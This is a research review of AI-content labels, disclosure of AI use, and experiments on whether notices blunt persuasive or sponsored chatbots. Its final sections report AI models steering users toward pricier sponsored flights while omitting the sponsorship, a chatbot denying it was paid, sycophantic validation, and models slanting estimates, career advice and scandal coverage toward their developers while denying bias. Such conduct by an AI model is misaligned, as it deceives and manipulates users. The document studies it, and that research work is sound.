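Better wording could help people draw the right conclusion. "AI illustration: no photograph of this event exists" would help them decide how to treat the picture without implying that the event never happened. For a faked confession, "This person never said these words" would be clearer still. Someone who knows the facts would have to write both labels, because software that detects AI images can't determine what happened or what a person said. And no AI label, however well worded, would apply to a genuine photograph of an old flood that someone posts as yesterday's news.

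## Who labels AI use, and how labels affect unlabelled content

In most experiments on AI labels, researchers know which items AI made and can label them. Outside experiments, either the person who used AI has to disclose it or a platform has to detect it. Often neither happens, so people see both labelled and unlabelled AI content. The protection they get depends on how much AI content is labelled and on what they conclude when an item has no label.

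### The cost of admitting it

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on actors ranging from professors and analysts to investment funds. In all of them, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss.

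The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law requiring disclosure would not remove it. Unless everyone obeyed the law, people who disclosed would also be at a disadvantage to rivals who did not.

Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more than disclosing did. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosing lowers trust in a designer by 18 points and being exposed lowers it by 30 (both figures are invented). A designer who cares only about trust would then do better to disclose if the chance of exposure is above 18/30, or 60%, and to hide the AI use if it is lower.

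In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to beliefs that using AI is not the normal way to do the job, shows less commitment to it and makes the result less authentic. They warn that the penalty could encourage people to hide their AI use, and could fall only on those who comply with disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

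AI disclosures do not always reduce trust. Prajod and colleagues found no measurable loss of trust when they tested one-line notices on news articles. *Feeling iffy about generative AI*, a study of disclosures by journalists, found that every kind of AI disclosure lowered trust, but that the effect depended on readers' politics, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

### Disclosing early or being found out

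An established institution may lose less by disclosing AI use than an individual does. In a December 2024 experiment reported in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. The messages covered subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had helped to make them. Some participants saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated or edited the message, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw no notice. A final group saw no notice and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to say so.

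Early disclosure lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 on a seven-point scale, and saying "edited" instead of "generated" did not help. Early disclosure seems to have had almost no effect on trust in the CDC, whereas late discovery lowered it by about half a point. Long and colleagues report that disclosure overall reduced trust in the agency by 0.18, but that figure apparently combines the early and late groups. If the five groups were about equal in size, the early groups' share of the loss is roughly 0.01.

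People who saw an early disclosure also learned less. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but this appears to be a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. With an average score of 79%, it amounts to about three percentage points, or a quarter of a question on an eight-question test. The badge itself probably did not distract people, since those who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no badge.

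Because these were the CDC's own messages, any extra doubt about them was a mistake. The experiment therefore shows a harm of disclosure, but it could not show the benefit of warning people about AI messages that contain errors.

The results also suggest that voluntary labels are likely to be most common on content from people who had little intention of deceiving anyone. The CDC will need people's trust again next year, so it has good reason to label its AI content and avoid a scandal, even if the labels make its messages slightly less credible. Someone who wants one fake picture to spread from an anonymous account has no reputation to protect, and so has little reason to label it.

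Ordinary creators also have reasons not to disclose AI use. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator of finance posts who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator saw this as a minor adjustment and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. LeeYouk interviewed only two creators, but the worry fits the evidence that labelled posts can get less engagement.

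### How often AI content carries a label

Newspapers seldom disclose AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 outlets they checked, 186 had no public policy on AI.

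Some of the paper's authors work for Pangram's maker, which has an interest in showing that the detector works. But detector errors could hardly explain the low disclosure rate. On a test set of 1,000 articles, a rival detector agreed with 78% of Pangram's AI verdicts. Even if the other 22% were all mistakes, and all seven disclosures came from articles that AI did help to write, the disclosure rate would still be under 5%. None of the labelling laws described earlier covers text in American newspapers.

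Disclosure of AI use would have been useful to readers. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles flagged as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in human-written news.

Self-published novelists also seem rarely to disclose AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an analysis by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, which found that none of the books with substantial detected AI text disclosed it. Without disclosure, readers guess. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 5.7% of those for gardening books. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. A false accusation harms an author in much the same way as disclosing AI use does.

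Social media platforms do better, partly because they no longer rely only on users' honesty. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes a test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's new transparency duties took effect. Researchers used ten popular AI tools to make images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%. Most of the files contained hidden signals marking them as AI-made, yet TikTok labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools. On Instagram and YouTube, some labels appear only in a post's description, which people have to tap to see.

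The rate was lower for deepfakes on important subjects. The same researchers searched the platforms for topics such as floods, war and Donald Trump, examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand and identified 43 as deepfakes. Platforms had labelled 14 of these (33%). With so few deepfakes, the true share could be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing deepfakes, and if those were less likely to have labels, the true rate is lower.

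| What researchers checked | Period | Share with a label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| American newspaper articles flagged as AI (Russell and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | 3.5% |
| AI posts on TikTok, including those with only an AI hashtag (audit cited in *Drowning in AI Slop*) | June 2025 | About half |
| AI posts on Instagram, counted the same way (same audit) | June 2025 | Under a quarter |
| AI test files uploaded to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*) | September 2026 | 61% |
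| Deepfakes found by searching for risky subjects (*Drowning in AI Slop*) | August 2026 | 33% |

The audits used different methods, so the table shows progress only roughly, but platforms do seem to be labelling more than they did in 2025. Platforms and users may not have broken the law despite the low rate for risky deepfakes, because the EU names prominent marking as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but does not prescribe it, and private users are exempt from labelling deepfakes. Rates may have risen since 2 December 2026, when the grace period for hidden marks ended.

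### What people conclude from a missing label

Labelling only some items may not be better than labelling none, because labels may also affect how people see unlabelled items. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described one such effect, the implied-truth effect, in a 2020 study of warnings on false news. As Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise it, people who see labels on some items trust the rest more because they assume the rest have passed a fact check.

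When fact-checkers label some false posts, people can reasonably infer that a post without a label is more likely to be true. Suppose that 40 of every 100 posts are false and that fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 posts without a label, 20 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled post is false has dropped from 40% to 25%. People should then trust unlabelled posts somewhat more. This makes them more likely to believe the 60 true posts, but also the 20 false ones that the fact-checkers missed. People who think fact-checkers catch every false post will believe all 80.

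A missing AI label suggests at most that AI did not make the image, and a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, claims were false equally often with AI-generated and human-made images, so a missing label gave people no reason to believe a claim. Yet participants who saw AI labels on other posts were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. One of these false claims was that a new species was taking over Chernobyl.

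Höltervennhoff and colleagues do not report this effect in percentages, but their statistical model's coefficients imply that people rejected these false claims about three percentage points less often. The improvement on false claims with AI images was about the same size.

They give two possible explanations. People may have taken a missing label to mean that the platform had found nothing wrong, as in the implied-truth effect. Or the labels may have drawn attention to the dangers of AI and away from older tricks such as cropping a photograph or taking it out of context. Two results fit the first explanation poorly. People did not become measurably more likely to believe true claims with human-made images, although those had no label either. Two thirds of the people who saw only correct labels also said they had noticed AI images without one, so many of them did not think the labelling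 was complete.

The effect may also be limited to pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on news headlines.

### When partial labelling misleads more people

Suppose that 100 false images circulate and a different 100 people see each one. Without labels, 40% of viewers believe the image they see, so 4,000 people are misled. A platform then labels 30 of the images. Belief falls to 30% among people who see a labelled image, but rises to 45% among people who see one of the other 70, because they take the missing label as a sign that the image is real.

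| Images labelled | Misled by labelled images | Misled by unlabelled images | Total misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no labelling scheme | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 900 | 3,150 | 4,050 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Labelling 30 images stops 300 people from believing a false image but leads 350 others to believe one. If labelling lowers belief in labelled false images by f and raises belief in unlabelled ones by r, it breaks even when r/(r + f) of false images are labelled, which here is 5/15, or one third. If the rise were only 2 in every 100, the break-even share would be 17%, and if the rise were as large as the fall, it would be 50%.

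In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, half of the false posts carried a label. By a calculation from their model, labelling reduced belief in false claims with AI images by about as much as it increased belief in false claims with human-made images. The net harm came from true claims with AI images, which about five percentage points fewer people believed by the same calculation.

The effect of labels depends on how many of all false images they cover, including genuine photographs with false captions, which AI labels cannot cover. If half of the 100 false images were such photographs, a platform that labelled every AI image would cover only 50. A platform that labelled a third of the AI images, about the rate researchers found for risky deepfakes, would cover 17. In that case, if viewers became more willing to believe the photographs too, as they did in the experiment, 4,245 people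 would be misled, 245 more than with no labels.

The size of the rise probably also depends on how much AI content is labelled. Someone who has hardly ever seen a label is unlikely to read much into a missing one, so a platform with very few labels may do less harm than this calculation implies. As labels become more common and reliable, people may rely more on their absence, and each AI post left unlabelled would then mislead a larger share of the people who see it. The number of views also matters more than the number of posts. The deepfakes in the 2026 platform audit had a median of 160,000 views, and a single unlabelled one that reaches millions can outweigh hundreds of labels on obscure posts.

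### Labels that do not depend on honesty

When an AI tool adds hidden marks that the platform reads, labelling doesn't depend on creators volunteering that they used AI, which the trust penalty discourages. But taking a screenshot can be enough to remove the marks. Platforms could then use software to judge whether an image looks AI-generated, but such software makes mistakes, and a wrong label can hurt an honest photographer. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its own detection system, though not those based on firmer evidence. This protects creators who were wrongly labelled, but people who did use AI can remove the label too.

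Another approach is to mark authentic content. YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice in the description of some videos whose embedded records confirm that they were. If such notices became common, people would have less reason to treat an unmarked picture as genuine, though the notices would not show whether a caption was accurate.

An easier improvement would be for platforms to keep the AI marks in the files they receive. The researchers who uploaded the test files downloaded them again where they could, and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, although OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect those companies' marks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. Someone who downloads a labelled picture and posts it elsewhere may therefore lose the label unintentionally.

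## Does disclosing a chatbot's sponsor, purpose or known bias weaken its influence?

Unlike a labelled picture or post, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt its arguments to the person, so a notice in a live conversation has more to counteract. Five experiments have tested such notices on people talking to real AI models. Only one of the notices, which showed people the chatbot's aim and instructions, clearly reduced the chatbot's influence.

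### Showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 British adults to rate one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale. Each person exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, then rated it again. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone knew anyway. When the card and banner also disclosed the chatbot's purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

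The fuller card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the main part of its instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. It also stated that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adjust its approach accordingly.

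People who saw this card seem to have resisted the chatbot during the conversation. They reported arguing against it more in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. They were not significantly angrier than people who saw only the AI label, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Their resistance looks more like scrutiny of the arguments than resentment at being persuaded. About 79% of them remembered the notice of purpose. If the notice affected only the people who remembered it, it cut the chatbot's influence on them by about 8.6 points, or roughly two thirds.

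The main doubt is whether the ratings reflect people's real opinions. Someone who has just read that a chatbot aims to change their opinion may put the slider back near its first position to avoid looking gullible. The open disagreement in the chats suggests that the disclosure affected more than the ratings, although people might have disagreed for the same reason.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found AI especially persuasive, so most chatbots will probably move opinions less than this one did. That choice probably doesn't explain the notice's effect, because the notice reduced the shift in opinion by 7.6 points for the more persuadable half of the policies and by 6.2 points for the rest.

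A policy has no correct rating, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice left people with better opinions. Some resistance was probably justified, because in the earlier experiment automated fact-checking rated only 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model had this kind of instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which may have made fewer mistakes.

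### Choosing a book or a fund

Rating a policy costs nothing. In two other experiments people made choices that affected what they would receive, and the notices did much less.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and either listed the books neutrally or tried to sell the sponsored ones. One group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one.

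| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books, no notice | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books subtly, no notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

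People who had noticed bias picked out the books they thought the system favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. People who had noticed no bias scored zero.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

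The labels may have done little because the chatbot steered people partly through what it said about the other books. It praised sponsored books at length but described their rivals briefly and blandly, or with caveats. The more negatively it described the rivals, the more often people chose the sponsored book, though Salvi and colleagues did not vary this experimentally. A "Sponsored" label gives people a reason to doubt the praise for that book, but doesn't prompt them to doubt a lukewarm description of another. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

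Telling the chatbot to be subtle and to describe all the books at similar length reduced its success by 20.5 points, more than three times as much as the warning and labels did. Limiting how a chatbot may promote a sponsor's products might therefore reduce its influence more than a label would. But people were also less likely to detect the subtle version, and it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

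The people the chatbot steered may not have been worse off. Everyone could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels throughout.

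*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a choice with a right answer. Investors decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The second fund always paid about 2.2% more to someone investing 100 units a period (94 × 0.97 = 91.18, compared with 98 × 0.91 = 89.18), while the first paid about 3.4% more to someone investing 45 units.

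A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the two funds, picked at random. It was presented to some investors as a neutral AI adviser. Others read that their bank provided it, and that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus based on which fund the investor chose.

| | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% |
| Chatbot promotes the worse fund, neutral | 34.4% |
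| Chatbot promotes the worse fund, bank's interest disclosed | 35.2% |
| Chatbot promotes the better fund, neutral | 87.2% |
| Chatbot promotes the better fund, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% |

Disclosing the bank's interest had no measurable effect in either direction. But Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so investors had to infer for themselves that it was the one the chatbot recommended. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more expert and so offset some of the suspicion. An experiment that varied the name and the bonus separately could check this.

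Competent investors, meaning those who invested at least 67 units a period, were not protected either. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% chose the better one, with or without the disclosure.

### Notices that people overlook

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined whether people notice a label at all. They built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers, and 179 people in the United States used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For 58 of them, each answer containing an ad had a "Sponsored" link in its bottom right corner. About half of the 58 did not notice the link, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

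Hardly anyone clicked the link to an explanation of the ads. About 18 people instead raised the ads with the chatbot, asking whether it was advertising to them or telling it to remove the part about Nike. One complained that it had denied being paid. People who respond this way need a chatbot that answers honestly as well as a visible label. *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues' later account of the experiment, recommends building controls over ads into the chat. It also compares chatbot ads to an influencer's endorsements, which come from someone the audience already listens to.

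Some of the weak results could be due to people overlooking the labels, but not all of them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it, yet the label made no difference. Memory is an unreliable measure of whether people noticed a label, though, because 29.5% of those who saw no label also reported remembering one.

Salvi and colleagues measured detection in the book experiment by asking whether the assistant was biased. Someone who saw every label might not describe an openly sponsored recommendation as biased, so the score of 35.1% doesn't necessarily mean that about two thirds of people missed the labels. Even if only half the group had noticed the labels, and the labels had affected nobody else, the labels' effect on those who noticed would be about 11 points, less than a third of the chatbot's own effect.

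### Lower trust with little change in judgement

People who saw unlabeled ads from the GPT-4o version of Tang's chatbot rated it as more credible and helpful than people who saw no ads did. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Labeling the ads lowered these ratings, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether it made people less likely to buy anything.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured both trust and influence in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no banner above the chat, and some saw one saying that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it "may agree with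 and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of these warnings added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no measurable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by about 0.1 to 0.2 (Cohen's d). But the warnings did not significantly weaken people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise and make amends.

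The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The strongest warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 (Cohen's d) and their trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11. These effects are nearly equal, but only the effect on trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the confidence interval for the effect on belief extends to 0.20. They also measured that belief with a single question, which is usually noisier than a set of questions and so tends to shrink a standardised effect. The evidence on making amends is stronger, because the confidence interval for the strongest warning rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

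A warning about flattery is also hard to use, because people can't tell from "may agree" whether the chatbot is flattering them in the current conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The warnings also did not change how understood and validated people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings.

### How much influence each notice removed

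The experiments measured different things, so the fairest comparison is the share of the chatbot's influence that each notice removed. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page, and the notice reduced that increase by 5.7 points, or 15%.

| Notice | Influence without the notice | Removed by the notice | Share removed (95% range) |
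|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a campaign chatbot | 12.6 points of support | About 0 | About 0 (−20% to 19%) |
| The same, plus purpose and instructions | 12.6 points of support | 6.8, adjusted for initial views | 54% (35% to 73%) |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels on books | 38.8 percentage points | 5.7 | 15% (−3% to 32%) |
| Bank's interest in the choice of fund, when the chatbot promotes the worse one | 29.3 percentage points | 0.8 | 3% (−24% to 29%) |

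A negative share would mean that the notice made the chatbot more influential. The ranges are slightly too narrow because they include the published margin of error for each notice's effect but not the uncertainty in the chatbot's influence without a notice. The labels removed 17% of the influence when measured against the chatbot that described books neutrally. The flattery experiment cannot be added to the table because it had no non-flattering chatbot for comparison.

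### Why one notice did so much better

Salvi and colleagues could not confirm a modest effect because their study had too little statistical power. They planned for a difference of about 10 percentage points, with 400 people in each group. Detecting a real drop of 5.7 points four times out of five would have required nearly 1,200 people per group. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 54% and 15%, which is almost three standard errors wide. The fund experiment was noisier still, but its range also ends well below half.

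The notices also differed in how specific they were, and the shares in the table follow that order. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card gave the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal. The labels on books showed what the chatbot was selling but not its method. The bank's notice did not identify the fund that earned the bonus. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied only the notice's content and kept the chatbot the same, so their result is direct evidence that content can matter, though people may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. Ibrahim and colleagues also varied only the notice, and their more detailed warnings had no clear effect on people's judgement. But those warnings described flattery only as a possibility, although the chatbot was instructed to take the user's side.

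Two results fit this explanation less well. The students in Cain's study followed a suggested figure even when they knew which way its author was trying to push them. And when Salvi and colleagues revealed everything at the end, only about 5% of people gave up their book, though by then they had already chosen it and their only alternative was a dollar.

Perhaps disclosure protects opinions better than choices, because someone rating a policy can resist a chatbot by leaving their rating unchanged, while someone choosing a book has to pick one. The flattery experiment suggests this is not the full explanation, because it also measured opinions and intentions, and its warnings had little effect on them.

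Another possibility is that disclosure weakens a chatbot's influence only if people have another view to return to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had rated the policy a few minutes earlier, so anyone who distrusted the chatbot could return to their first answer. People choosing a book had no earlier answer, and much of what they knew about the alternatives came from the same chatbot. In the flattery experiment, people had a view of their own conflict, but the chatbot was encouraging them to keep it, so returning to that view would have had the same result as accepting the flattery.

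That account fits all four results, but it was proposed after they were known. The investors who usually chose well without advice could have relied on their own judgement, but the bank's notice did not lead more of them to do so. They may not have formed a judgement before the chatbot began advising them.

### An experiment that could separate these explanations

The fund task would suit such an experiment because it has a right answer. Researchers could randomly assign investors to four groups, all run at the same time. One group would see no notice, one would see "your bank gains from your choice", one would see "your bank gains if you choose Fund A", and one would see that Fund A notice along with the chatbot's instructions. Half of each group would provisionally choose a fund before the chat. After the chat, everyone would rate both funds and then make a choice that affected their pay.

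If specificity matters, more detailed notices should reduce the chatbot's influence more. If opinions are easier to protect than choices, the ratings should recover while the paid choices do not. If people need an earlier choice to return to, the notices should mainly help those who had already made a provisional one. About 370 people per group would be enough to distinguish a notice that removes half the influence from one that removes 15%. Detecting any effect from the weaker notice would take about 1,900 per group.

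The task would also show whether a notice that weakens the chatbot's influence leaves people better off. Suppose a notice halved that influence in both directions. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one would rise from 34% to 49%. When it promoted the better fund, the share would fall from 87% to 75%. The notice would improve choices on average only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time. Such a notice would have helped customers of the Indian insurance agents, who overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies, but it would hurt customers of a bank whose own fund was usually the cheapest.

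## Do AI models disclose their own interests, and are their answers fairer when they do?

Researchers wrote the notices in those five experiments. When a chatbot works a sponsor's product into its answer, the user may learn of the sponsorship only if the chatbot discloses it.

Some of a model's interests come from the prompt, the instructions a company gives it before the user types anything. A travel site might ask a model to favour airlines that pay commission. Other interests may come from training, such as a tendency to favour the company that developed the model, known as own-company bias. Researchers test for this bias by asking the same question many times, changing only the company it mentions, and comparing the answers.

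### Sponsors in the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the booking assistant on a travel site. The prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a bias toward particular airlines could not explain the results. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from 28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

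A second test measured disclosure when the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. On average, 65% of those replies left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. The models that usually left out the price were mostly older or weaker ones, but leading models often left out the sponsorship.

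In Wu and colleagues' study, the models showed bias in which flights they mentioned, what they left out and how favourably they described each flight. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of the replies that mentioned both. The study found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers, so users could not have detected the bias by checking those facts.

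The 65% figure depends on what counts as disclosure, which Wu and colleagues left to another model, GPT-4o, to judge. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten models whose weights anyone can download, and compared three judges on the same 1,000 replies. Two judges found undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of the replies and the other found it in 5%, presumably because they disagreed about how clear a mention has to be.

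The size of the bias also varied by user. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. In a separate test of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues found that raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A notice stating the size of the commission would have given these users almost no idea how biased their advice was.

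Instructing a model to put customers first does not work reliably. In Wu and colleagues' tests, many models favoured the customer more when the prompt told them to, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Newer versions have replaced the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested. Maier and colleagues' tests included two models that Alibaba released in February and April 2026, which recommended the sponsored flight 81% and 73% of the time. Both are small open models, so their results are weak evidence about how today's best models treat sponsors.

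### Interests absorbed in training

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for own-company bias by asking models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. The user mentioned that they were thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers varied which of six companies the user named. The user's choice of company has no bearing on whether the bubble pops, so a model that gives a lower probability when the user names its developer is making that investment look safer than it otherwise would.

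Three Claude models estimated a lower chance of a collapse when the user mentioned Anthropic than when the user mentioned another company. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such bias. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias in the opposite direction, with an estimate 1.2 points higher when the user mentioned Google.

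Some of the models' reasoning suggests that they took the question to be about the company. Betley and colleagues therefore tried another question, in which the user shared a sceptical tweet about AI that tagged a company, then asked how likely *any* company was to reach human-level AI with current methods. The tag was irrelevant, but Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3 points higher when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

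To see what the models disclosed, Betley and colleagues had another model read their reasoning and their answers and sort each into one of four categories:

- admits: the model says that the conflict of interest affected its answer
- mentions: it raises the conflict but does not say whether it had any effect
- does not mention: it says nothing about the conflict
- denies: it says or implies that its answer is unbiased

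Nobody can tell whether a single answer is biased, since an unbiased model might also say 45%. The researchers could only estimate what share of all the answers was biased. Let q be the share of answers that fall on the side favouring the developer when the user names some other company, and p the share that do so when the user names the developer. Suppose that a biased answer always falls on the favourable side, and that an unbiased one does so with probability q. If s is the share of biased answers, then p = s + (1 − s)q, which gives

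s = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If 50% of answers are favourable when the user names another company and 65% are when the user names the developer, then s is 0.15/0.5, or 30%. Out of 100 answers where the user names the developer, 30 are biased and 35 of the other 70 are favourable by chance, which makes 65 favourable answers.

Betley and colleagues then matched the biased answers to the four categories in the way that makes the model look most open. For example, the 65 favourable answers might consist of 1 that admits the bias, 20 that mention the conflict, 24 that do not mention it and 20 that deny any bias. The method assumes that the 30 biased answers include the 1 admission and all 20 mentions, so at least 9 biased answers must have neither admitted the bias nor mentioned the conflict.

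On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned that Anthropic had made them, but they rarely said that this had affected the estimate. Such admissions appeared in at most 3.2% of any model's reasoning, so Betley and colleagues merged them with the mentions. With the tweet, Claude hardly ever mentioned the conflict of interest.

One answer from Opus 4.8 shows why disclosing an interest may not help. The model first said that Anthropic had made it and advised "appropriate skepticism", then put the chance of a collapse at 45%, below the 50% that was typical when the user named another company. The user has to guess how sceptical to be. On average, Opus 4.8's estimates were 3.2 points lower when the user named Anthropic, so a reader who ignored the notice would be 3.2 points too low, while one who added 10 points to be safe would be 6.8 points too high.

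The researchers also tested career advice. The user had an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. When Anthropic had made the offer, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. A notice could warn the user that Anthropic made the model, but the user would still not know which papers the model had left out.

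These biases were mostly small, and Betley and colleagues warn against using them to rank companies. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals. GPT models may also have shown no bias because they have no preference for OpenAI. In that case, the tests provide little evidence about whether GPT models would keep a preference out of their answers if they had one.

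### Bad news about the developer

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested a wider range of models for bias toward the companies that made them. The study gave 21 models, three from each of seven companies, 206 damaging news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether a story was a reason to boycott the company. Other models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and completeness.

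The partiality measure compares how favourably a company's models discuss its own scandals with how favourably they discuss other companies' scandals. It accounts for some models being more favourable to every company and some scandals being less serious. A score of 1 would mean that a model fully defended its developer and fully condemned all the others, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
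|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
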